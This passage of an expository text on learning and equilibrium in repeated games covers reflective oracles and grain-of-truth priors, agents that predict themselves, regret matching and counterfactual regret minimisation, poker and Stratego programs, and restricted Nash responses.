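Foster and Young extend the theorem to all finite games with normally distributed shifts in the payoffs, but for these games they show only that failure has a positive probability. Such shifts can turn any game into one that resembles matching pennies, though this may be very unlikely. For example, the two drivers on a narrow road each get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they crash. If every payoff is shifted with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that one driver comes to prefer crashing while the other still wants to avoid it is about 1 in 10²⁴, so the extension has no practical relevance to a game like this.

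### Averages that look like equilibrium

Foster and Young point out that players who can't predict each other may still look predictable to an observer. The courier and rival who forecast by counting, a method known as fictitious play, are an example. In games like matching pennies, how often each player takes each action approaches the equilibrium mix. In the long run, the rival is at L in 62.5% of rounds and the courier in 37.5%.

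An economist could rely on these figures to learn how often each gate is in use, but they help the courier little. Its forecast that the rival will be at L approaches 0.625, but the rival follows a rule that fixes its gate in each round, so the forecast is always off by at least about 0.375. A 62.5% chance of the rival being at L also makes both gates look equally good, so the forecast gives the courier almost no guidance on which to choose.

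A forecast can also be right about a population but wrong about each member of it. Suppose that 62.5% of the rivals the courier might have met would go to L in the next round and the rest would go to R. A forecast of 0.625 is then correct for a rival drawn at random, but the courier faces one particular rival, who belongs to one group or the other. Foster and Young consider players whose forecasts always make correct use of what play has revealed about the opponent's payoffs. These forecasts approach equilibrium but stay wrong about almost every individual opponent. The average would be a good guide if the courier met a new rival each day, or if a rival's tastes changed daily for reasons of its own, but the theorem assumes one opponent with fixed tastes.

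### Games that reward coordination

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players must be able to predict every strategy in the set, including ones that no sensible opponent would use. For the drivers, the evil twin of "always keep left" is an oncoming driver who always takes the side that leads to a crash. That driver would crash too, so a rational driver who could predict the other's side would never choose this strategy. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn to predict the play that results when both choose near-best responses, and proves that this is enough for play to approach an approximate equilibrium.

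The weaker requirement helps only in some games. In the driving game, a driver who commits to the left gets 1 against an opponent who responds in its own interest, which is more than the 0.5 guaranteed by choosing at random. In the courier game, a rival that responds in its own interest is the evil twin, and it leaves the courier with 0 instead of 3.75. Norman finds that the conflict between learning and optimising remains in games of this second kind, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, if the players are impatient enough.

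This problem doesn't arise in coordination games or in the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Conflict alone therefore doesn't prevent learning. Two negotiators who disagree about the terms but both lose if talks collapse can settle on an outcome, and then each can predict the other without either of them randomising.

Norman's positive result is narrower than it may seem. In his main example, each player in a coordination game knows that the other's strategy depends on no more than a fixed number of recent rounds, and considers all such strategies equally likely. He shows that some near-best responses lead the players to eventually coordinate and keep doing so, but not that every pair of rational players will. The argument fails if they don't know a limit on the other's memory, because an opponent could always do something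 new later.

### Players who settle for nearly the best

Foster and Young's argument depends on players who act on even the smallest difference in payoff. If the courier expects 4 from L and 3.6 from R but will accept a slightly lower payoff, it can randomise between them, so the equation that almost never holds doesn't need to hold. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who tolerate small losses like this. Each holds a hypothesis about the others' strategies, tests it against their recent actions and replaces it when it fails. In every round, each player's strategy is nearly a best response to its hypothesis. According to Norman, the economist Yuichi Noguchi has built a similar procedure into the players' prior beliefs and proved that their play approaches an approximate equilibrium if their choices vary smoothly with the payoffs.

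The same change also works for players who forecast by counting. If the courier and the rival choose by the noisy-rationality formula with β = 0.5, they settle into choosing L with the same probabilities as before, 0.452 and 0.649. Since they now choose at random with steady probabilities, counting gives each a correct forecast of the other. But the courier earns 0.17 less per round than its best response would, and the rival concedes 0.43 more than it has to.

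This works only if both sides keep passing up gains they can see. To lose less, the players must be closer to perfectly rational, which makes them harder to predict. Suppose the two gates would look equally good to the courier, except that its forecast of the rival is off by 0.01. This error moves the courier's probability of choosing L by only 0.02 when β = 0.5, but can move it from 0.5 to 0.9997 when β = 50. A nearly rational courier therefore reacts strongly to errors in its forecast, and the rival has to anticipate those errors to predict what the courier will do.

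Nachbar's 2003 paper shows that a diverse and learnable set of strategies contains neither a best response nor a sufficiently close approximation to one, even if the players randomise. Norman notes that this result is consistent with the case of noisy players who forecast by counting each other's past actions. Each believes that the other uses one fixed probability, but neither does, because both respond to past play. Their forecasts become accurate only because their behaviour gradually comes to resemble what they had wrongly assumed.

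## Priors wide enough to include the other players

A more direct solution than noisy choice is a prior that gives some weight to opponents who reason as the learner does. A learner can predict an opponent with a simple program by running that program. But if the courier and the rival both try this, the courier's program runs the rival's, which runs the courier's, and so on, and neither ever chooses a gate.

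Adding missing strategies to the prior one at a time doesn't work. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with the grim-trigger strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a class that contains its own best responses. Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. For example, a player that has defected might do well to cooperate again, in case its opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the class does that. Adding this response changes what each player should expect, which changes the best responses again. The players need a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

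### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't settle by itself. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question specifies a program that can toss coins, an input, a possible output such as L, and a number p. The question is whether the program outputs L with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers

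- yes if the probability is above p;
- no if it is below p;
- yes or no at random, with any odds, if it is exactly p.

Some programs never finish. If a program outputs L with probability 0.3, outputs R with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats it as choosing L with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Every program therefore counts as a complete strategy, and nobody has to work out which programs finish.

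The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output L with probability above ½, and then do the opposite, outputting R if the answer is yes and L if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs L with probability 1 − r.

- If r is below ½, the program outputs L more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes, and r should be 1.
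- If r is above ½, the program outputs L less than half the time, so r should be 0.
- If r is exactly ½, the program outputs L with probability ½, and the oracle may answer with any odds, including these.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin. The program, written to defy prediction, then produces each output half the time, just as a player chooses each side half the time in the equilibrium of matching pennies.

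An oracle has to answer every possible question consistently, including questions about programs that ask about each other. Wyeth and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such oracles exist. Kakutani's theorem also gives a standard proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

With a reflective oracle, a player can predict a rival without running its program. The player asks whether the rival will go to L with probability greater than p, choosing each p to halve the remaining range. If the true probability is 0.3, the oracle answers no for p = ½, yes for ¼ and no for ⅜. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. The courier and the rival can both do this without either program waiting for the other.

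### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues consider every strategy that a program can follow if it can toss coins and query one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every ordinary computable strategy. Since programs are finite texts, they can be listed, and a prior can give each one a positive weight, such as ½ for the first, ¼ for the second and ⅛ for the third.

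A player's forecast of its opponent is the weighted average of all these strategies, with the weights updated by Bayes' rule. At the start of play, the strategies after the twentieth have a combined weight of less than one in a million, so a program can calculate the average almost exactly from the first twenty. Later rounds may require more of the list, but the program can reach any precision it needs. A strategy that chooses its actions with these average probabilities is therefore also in the class. The average also contains a grain of truth about every opponent in the class, because every strategy has a positive weight.

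The proof also covers priors that favour simple opponents, such as one that gives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to a program whose shortest description has n bits. No program can calculate these weights exactly, and they add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with a program that queries the oracle about its own output, so that the oracle fills in the missing probability. The bound on forecasting errors for players with a grain of truth implies that a player with this prior would misjudge a 1,000-bit opponent's probabilities by 0.1 or more in at most about 35,000 rounds on average.

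The class must also contain the best response to this forecast. A program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but if two actions are exactly equally good, it could go on calculating forever without finding out. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by constructing another program that outputs L with probability

½ + ½ · (V(L) − V(R)),

where V is the value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½ and chooses L if the answer is yes.

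Suppose the courier expects the rival at L with probability 0.6 and cares only about the current round. L is then worth 4 and R is worth 3.6, or 0.4 and 0.36 on the new scale. The constructed program outputs L with probability 0.52, which is above ½, so the oracle answers yes and the courier goes through L. If the courier instead expects the rival at L with probability 0.625, both gates are worth 3.75 and the program outputs L with probability exactly ½, so the oracle may answer at random and the courier may randomise.

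If the courier and the rival each respond in this way to the other's actual program, the oracle's random answers must lead the courier to choose L with probability 0.375 and the rival with probability 0.625. With any other odds, one of them would have a strictly better gate, and the oracle would have to give that player a definite answer. These probabilities are therefore the equilibrium mix. Wyeth and colleagues prove more generally that every computable game has a Nash equilibrium that programs with a reflective oracle can play.

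### Learning in a known game

Players who have to learn each other's strategies now meet the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If each starts with the mixture as its belief about the others, their play in any computable repeated game comes arbitrarily close to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising, choosing each side about half the time, even though each player always has a deterministic best response.

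Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that convergence in repeated games followed immediately from their construction. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, correct this. The earlier paper constructed a class of environments, each combining a game's rules with the other players' behaviour. But Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns beliefs about each player's strategy, and the 2016 paper neither constructed the right class of strategies nor proved that it met the theorem's conditions. It also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

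### Learning in an unknown game

A Bayesian player that doesn't know the game may explore too little, even if its prior contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players of matching pennies don't know the rules or that they have an opponent. Player A, who wins when the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. Player B always plays heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins the rest, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

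Both players can be acting rationally on their beliefs. Suppose B's prior makes it very probable that any departure from "always heads" leads to zero reward forever. B then prefers to keep winning a third of the rounds, so it never tries tails and never learns that tails is harmless. A sticks to its sequence because of a similar belief. Both correctly predict what they see, but they never approach an equilibrium. In a known game, a player can't hold such a belief, because it knows the reward for each combination of actions.

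Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its belief and draws again. If B gives the punishing world a probability of 0.9, B acts on some other hypothesis in about one draw in ten, and may then discover that tails is safe. The player has to stay with each hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all the future reward that matters to it. Otherwise it could abandon a good plan before its reward arrived.

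Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the shared oracle can generate, each player plays close to a best response with probability approaching 1. The result holds in every computable game, including partially observable stochastic games, even if the players don't know at first that other players exist.

The guarantee compares a player with the best it could still do from its current position, so a player can satisfy it even after its exploration has led to a permanent disaster.

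### Why Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule this out

Foster and Young's theorem and the convergence results make different assumptions about payoffs. Foster and Young draw payoffs at random from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues assume that a program can calculate them. Programs can calculate only countably many numbers, so a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of producing one of them. A theorem about almost all payoffs can therefore be true without covering any of the games in which the players converge.

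Each additional random digit in the opponent's payoffs makes that opponent's prior weight about ten times smaller, which can add around 115 rounds in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more. With endless random digits, the bound on forecasting errors disappears. Payoffs in a real computer have finitely many digits, so the assumption of computable payoffs is mild in practice.

Players randomise only when they are exactly indifferent between actions, and such indifference is also possible here. The oracle's treatment of programs that never finish affects the forecasts. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this gives the oracle enough influence to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

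Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class lacks the diversity the theorem requires. Some strategies in the class randomise and have no similar deterministic strategy. For example, a strategy can query the oracle in round t about whether the t-th program on the list is more likely to choose L, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, and in the corresponding round the strategy that queries the oracle takes an action that the deterministic one would not take.

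### Agents that predict themselves

The players described so far predict their opponents but do not need to predict themselves. Wyeth and colleagues also apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI chooses each action by predicting its own later actions instead of planning them all. It keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about anyone else from its own choices.

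Meulemans and colleagues combine the two kinds of belief. Their agents consider possible "universes", each of which specifies how the agent itself and everything else, including other agents, behave. An agent's own action is then evidence about which universe it is in. This matters when agents resemble each other, for example because they are copies of the same AI model.

In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both agents care only about the current round.

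Suppose an agent assigns probability s to facing a copy of itself. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. But a copy will make the same choice, so the agent should assign a probability to the other's cooperation that is s higher if it cooperates than if it defects. The other agent's cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating looks better when 2s > 1, or s > ½.

Suppose both start with s = 0.2, so that they defect at first. Each round in which their actions match makes a copy more likely. After a run of mutual defection,

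s = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8m),

where m is the prior probability that an unrelated strategy would have defected in every round so far. Once m falls below ¼, s exceeds ½, and both agents cooperate from then on. If the agents believe that a quarter or more of unrelated strategies would defect forever against a defector, this never happens.

In classical game theory, both agents should defect for any value of s, since neither choice can influence the other. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, while under evidential decision theory it also considers what the action reveals. Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential theory because it allows cooperation and because it fits the models behind current AI systems, which estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist would reply that each copy could have earned 1 more by defecting.

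The choice of theory leads to a different kind of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium holds the others' strategies fixed when one player considers a change. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, no player expects to gain from a change after considering what the change would reveal about the others. Each player's beliefs must match what happens, but they can be wrong about actions nobody takes. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma qualifies if each player believes that its own defection would mean the other defects too, a belief neither tests because both cooperate.

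Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all players share one account of how their strategies are related and use it to judge such untested cases. If players don't treat their own actions as evidence about the others, the subjective version leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

Given a grain of truth, these agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all actions. For agents with partial observations and unknown rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence only to a weaker equilibrium, in which the agents' private histories are correlated. False beliefs about untried actions can then persist, as they did for the players of matching pennies who didn't know the game. They provide the grain of truth by extending the reflective oracle to these agents. They also prove that an alternative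 exists, a "reflective universal inductor", which can predict programs that use it for prediction.

A prior that favours short descriptions makes an agent expect others to be similar to it. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies take little more than 1,000 bits, but two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues argue that expecting similarity should often speed up learning, since an agent that recognises a similar opponent can use its knowledge of itself to predict how that opponent will act in new situations.

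Similarity is less useful in a conflict. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so even identical agents gain nothing by cooperating. In other games, an opponent can exploit the agent's belief that they are similar. An opponent that always defects looks like a copy until the agent first cooperates. The agent then earns 0 instead of 1 and learns that the opponent is not a copy. If the opponent instead matched the agent's choices until the stakes were higher and then defected, the agent could lose much more.

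### The obstacles for real systems

No ordinary program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers outright, but Leike and colleagues describe one that approximates them. At stage k, it searches for answers to the first k questions that are consistent when programs run for only k steps, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. If it can't extend its earlier answers consistently, it revises them. Each answer eventually converges, which makes the oracle limit-computable.

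This gives no usable running time, because nobody can tell when an answer has settled. An answer that has barely moved for a million stages may still change. The search is also enormous, with about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers at stage 10, when the programs have run for only ten steps. The bound of 35,000 rounds for a 1,000-bit opponent is therefore of little practical help, because it leaves out the calculation needed for each forecast.

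The players must also share an oracle, which is a strong assumption because there are many reflective oracles and they can give different answers. Suppose two drivers on a narrow road each ask their oracle which side the other is more likely to take, then take that side. An oracle that predicts left for both is consistent, and so is one that predicts right for both. If one driver has the first oracle and the other has the second, they crash. Repeated play might correct such a simple mistake, but the convergence theorems don't cover these drivers, because a strategy that relies on one oracle may not belong to the class built on another.

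A shared oracle thus provides much of the agreement that, by Nachbar's theorem, players need before they start learning. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, but neither case is much like a rival that hides its strategy and goal.

The theory does not require opponents that run ordinary programs to have an oracle. The class contains all of their strategies, so a learner with a reflective oracle could learn to predict any of them. A real learner, however, is itself an ordinary program and may face opponents with as much computing power as it has. Meulemans and colleagues regard today's AI systems as a practical counterpart of their agents, because the models behind them predict sequences of both actions and observations. But such a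 model is not guaranteed to give any weight to the strategy of the opponent it meets.

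## Playing well without trusting a model of the opponent

A learner whose prior may leave out its actual opponent can choose a policy that needs no prediction. In a two-player zero-sum game, its part of any Nash equilibrium is such a policy. Suppose that π* and σ* form an equilibrium worth v to the learner. Since σ* is a best response to π*, and the opponent gains whatever the learner loses, σ* already holds π* to the lowest reward it can get. Therefore

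V(π*, σ) ≥ V(π*, σ*) = v for every strategy σ,

whatever the opponent's habits, beliefs or depth of reasoning.

It also doesn't matter which equilibrium each player chooses. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, note that in such a game, one player's strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another. The players therefore don't need the prior agreement that learning to predict each other requires.

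The drawback is that the policy may miss easy gains. The courier's security mix, for example, earns 3.75 a round against a neutral agent when it could earn 8. Equilibrium policies do better in larger games, where opponents make worse mistakes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake in poker. A player may choose an action that loses money even against an equilibrium player, or may choose reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. An equilibrium policy automatically profits from the first kind but gains nothing from the second. In the courier game, a rival can make only the second kind of mistake.

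### Regret matching

We solved the courier game with two short equations, but larger games need a procedure. In regret matching, a player keeps a running total for each action a of how much more it would have earned by taking a in every round so far:

R(a) = Σₜ [u(a, σₜ) − u(πₜ, σₜ)],

where πₜ and σₜ are the two players' action probabilities in round t, and u is the expected reward. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

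Suppose the courier and the rival both follow this rule, starting with a coin toss. In round 1, gate L is worth 5 to the courier and gate R is worth 3, while its coin toss earns 4 on average. Its regret is 1 for L and −1 for R, so it chooses L with certainty in round 2.

| Round | Courier's probability of L | Rival's probability of L | Courier's totals afterwards (L, R) | Rival's totals afterwards (L, R) |
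|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1, 5 | 1, −11 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.00 | −4, 6 | 1, −7.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −10, 6 | 1, −1.7 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −16, 6 | 1, 4.3 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −9, 6 | −3.9, 5.5 |

The probabilities shift back and forth between the gates, much as they did when each player replied to the other's last move, but their averages approach the equilibrium. After ten rounds the courier's average probability of L is 0.349. A courier that used this average as its policy would be sure of 3.49 a round, close to the security value of 3.75.

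The averages improve because the two players' regrets per round add up to the exploitability of their average policies. The courier's regret is what the better gate would have earned against the rival's average mix, minus what the courier actually earned. The rival's regret is defined the same way. When we add the two, the courier's actual earnings cancel, because they are the rival's losses, leaving only the exploitability. After ten rounds, the players' regrets per round are 1.28 and 0.55, which add up to 1.83. The exploitability is 0.26 for the courier's average and 1.56 for the rival's, which also add up to 1.83 before rounding.

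If both regrets shrink to zero, the averages must therefore approach an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, give a bound on how quickly this happens. For a single decision with A actions and rewards that span a range of D, regret per round after T rounds is at most

D · √A / √T,

whatever the other player does. In the courier game that is 14.1/√T for each player, so after a million rounds the exploitability of the two averages adds up to at most 0.028.

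### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker player could apply regret matching to complete plans, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method that Zinkevich and colleagues introduced, applies the rule separately at each information set I. In each round, the regret for action a at I grows by

P₋ᵢ(I) · [u(I, a) − u(I)].

Here u(I) is the player's expected reward from I onwards under the current strategies, and u(I, a) is the same except that the player takes action a at I. The weight P₋ᵢ(I) is the probability that chance and the other player would bring the game to I if the player always chose the actions that lead there. The method is called "counterfactual" because the weight assumes this hypothetical play.

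Suppose the learner holds a queen and faces a $10 bet from an opponent who currently bets big with every king and one jack in five. The opponent then bets big 60% of the time, and one in six of these bets is with a jack. Folding loses $1 and calling loses an average of $7.33, so a learner that chooses between them by coin toss loses an average of $4.17. Its regret for not folding grows by 0.6 · 3.17 = 1.9, and its regret for not calling falls by the same amount, so it will fold in the next round. If the opponent then bluffs more often, the learner's regret for not calling will grow until it begins to call again.

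Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. A program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set separately, and its average strategy still approaches an equilibrium.

Researchers tested the method on heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and just under 10¹⁸ states. They grouped similar cards to reduce the game to about 1.65 × 10¹² states. After two billion rounds of self-play, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program in the simplified game, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The program could lose more in the full game, where opponents can tell apart cards that it treats as the same.

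### Poker programs

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) credits the equilibrium guarantee for the superhuman poker programs of the past decade, beginning with the solution of heads-up limit hold'em that Bowling and colleagues published in 2015. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, the program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017 (Fortune, 2019).

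Libratus's developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, then built Pluribus for the six-player game. Carnegie Mellon University describes a 10,000-hand match against 13 professionals, who played five at a time. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), with a standard error of 2.5. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, two-player programs had won at a higher rate. In a separate experiment, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. Pluribus did not adapt to any of these professionals.

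The strongest program in the two-player game now belongs to GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training. Provost and colleagues, who work there, report that in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 per hundred hands against their usual opponents. The program approximates an equilibrium during play and does not model its opponent. General-purpose language models still lost to it in March 2026, the best by 16 big blinds per hundred hands. *PokerSkill* (2026) gave a language model written poker rules and reduced the loss to 6.1 ± 6.6, too uncertain to distinguish from breaking even.

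These margins measure strength against particular opponents, not exploitability. Slumbot, for example, won its competition, but Provost and colleagues point out that it considers only a limited set of bet sizes, which leaves it vulnerable to an opponent who bets other amounts. Nobody can calculate exploitability for full-size no-limit hold'em, so researchers commonly use a test called local best response, as in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026). The test looks for a good reply without searching the whole game, so it gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

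### Stratego and other games with more to hide

In hold'em, an opponent can have 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for methods that track every possibility. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the program DeepNash reached the level of human experts by learning an approximate equilibrium through self-play. DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the best humans were still better.

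*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that in 2025 played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. It also won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side.

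Ataraxos learned by self-play, which in games with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies without settling, as the courier and the rival did. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues penalised the program for moving too far from random play. They allowed large policy changes early in training, when the penalty was strong, and reduced both as training went on. If they relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning, and often became easy to exploit. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the computing cost of the earlier Stratego program.

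During a game, Ataraxos generates many guesses about where the opponent's pieces are, plays out its possible moves against them, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. It learned to guess from games against itself, so it assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as it would. Ataraxos therefore relies on a fixed model of the opponent, and no theorem guarantees its results against a player who is very different from that model.

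*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) reported similar success in a real-time war game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

KataGo is a reason for caution about all these results. It was also far better than any human, yet it lost 97% of its games to an adversary that had trained against a copy of it. Niemeijer played 20 games against Ataraxos and had no copy of it. His failure to find a weakness is good evidence that people won't easily find one, but much weaker evidence that a program trained to look for one would also fail.

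### Three or more players

With three players, an equilibrium policy may guarantee a player much less than its expected payoff in that equilibrium. Suppose that three players each show heads or tails, and that a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. In one equilibrium, all three toss fair coins and average 0. In another, all three always show heads, because anyone who switched would pay 2 in total. If the learner tosses a coin while the others always show heads, each player is following an equilibrium policy, but the learner differs from the others half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. The learner loses even though the game is zero-sum and the other two have not colluded.

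Equilibrium selection is the problem of deciding which equilibrium to play. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium, the players are evenly spaced, which they can achieve in infinitely many ways. Suppose three players each calculate a different equilibrium. The first calculates positions of 0°, 120° and 240° and goes to 0°, the second calculates 60°, 180° and 300° and goes to 180°, and the third calculates 100°, 220° and 340° and goes to 340°. The first and third players end up 20° apart instead of 120°, even though all three calculated correctly.

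Equilibria also become harder to find. Brown and Sandholm note that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one in two-player general-sum games, and that zero-sum games with three or more players are at least as hard. This is because we can turn any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' total payoff.

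Pluribus therefore lacked the kind of guarantee that protects a two-player program. Facebook AI, which developed it with Carnegie Mellon, explains that the program's algorithms might not converge to an equilibrium in six-player poker, and that the goal was simply to beat strong humans in the long run. Pluribus did beat them, which suggests that the theoretical problem is mild in ordinary poker, where players mostly compete as individuals. The matches provide little evidence about how it would perform against several players working together.

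### Partly shared interests and unknown payoffs

Even with two players, the guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. Suppose Anna and Ben want to spend the evening together, but Anna prefers a concert and Ben prefers a match. Each gets 3 if they are together at their own favourite event, 2 if they are together at the other's favourite, and 0 if they go to different events. If each goes to their own favourite, each plays their part of a different equilibrium, and both get 0.

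There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise. Anna goes to the concert with probability 0.6, and each of them gets 1.2 on average. But if Ben always goes to the match, Anna gets only 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 on average. She could guarantee an average of 1.2 by going to the concert with probability 0.4 instead. The two probabilities differ because Anna's equilibrium mix makes Ben's options equally good for him, while her security mix gives her the same average reward whatever he does. In a zero-sum game the two calculations are the same, since making the opponent indifferent also fixes the learner's own average reward.

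The distinction is important when the learner doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. Suppose that the agent at the gates gets a for catching the courier at L, b for catching it at R, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, the courier makes both gates equally good for this agent by choosing L with probability

x = b / (a + b).

This formula doesn't include the courier's own rewards. If a = 10 and b = 6, it gives 0.375, as before. If the courier believes that a = 2 and b = 6, it will choose L with probability 0.75 and earn only 1.5 a round against an agent who stands at L. The security mix depends only on the courier's own rewards and earns 3.75 a round whatever the agent wants.

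A learner that knows only its own payoffs can therefore always calculate a security policy, but may not be able to calculate an equilibrium. Since the security policy is often too pessimistic outside zero-sum games, the learner may prefer to estimate the opponent's strategy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their methods for doing this do not require knowing the opponent's payoffs. The learner must then decide how much to trust the estimate.

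### Restricted Nash responses

Suppose the courier believes that it faces the neutral agent, which stands at L with probability 0.2. If the courier chooses L with a probability x above 0.375, it earns an average of 1.2 + 6.8x a round against that agent and at least 6(1 − x) against anyone. Compared with x = 0.375, choosing x = 0.5 earns 0.85 more a round if the courier is right and up to 0.75 less if it is wrong. Always choosing L earns 4.25 more if the courier is right, but it risks the entire 3.75 that x = 0.375 guarantees.

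Here the risk grows in proportion to the gain, but in larger games a learner can often get much of the gain for little of the risk. Johanson and colleagues proposed a method for finding such policies, the restricted Nash response. The learner imagines an opponent who must follow the model with probability w and can otherwise play however it likes, and it solves this modified game for an equilibrium. This amounts to choosing the policy π that maximises

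w · V(π, model) + (1 − w) · min over σ of V(π, σ).

With w = 0 the result is a security policy, and with w = 1 it is a best response to the model. For any w in between, no other policy with an equally good worst case earns more against the model, because such a policy would have a higher total and the learner would have chosen it instead.

In the courier game, the method switches abruptly. Always choosing L scores 8w and the security mix scores 3.75, so the courier switches from the security mix to always choosing L once w passes about 0.47. Poker has many more decisions, so the learner can change its play gradually as w rises, taking the safest opportunities first.

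Johanson and colleagues tested this in heads-up limit hold'em against seven programs. They watched each program play, typically for 5 million hands, and built a model of it. They calculated a best response to the model and a restricted response, choosing w so that the restricted response's exploitability was about 100 in the simplified game. The table gives results for three of the seven programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The "worst elsewhere" columns show each policy's worst result against the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program.

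| Target | Best response against target | Worst elsewhere | Restricted response against target | Worst elsewhere | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |

The best responses were nearly useless against any program except their target. The one designed for A80 lost 557 to A60, a program so weak that the best response designed for it could win 2,170 from it. The restricted responses gave up between a third and three quarters of the gain against the target, but they won two to seven times as much as the near-equilibrium program did and lost little to any program.

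Restricted responses also did better than best responses against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues built a player that chose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs that had played no part in its design, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A player that chose among four best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

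### Models built from few observations

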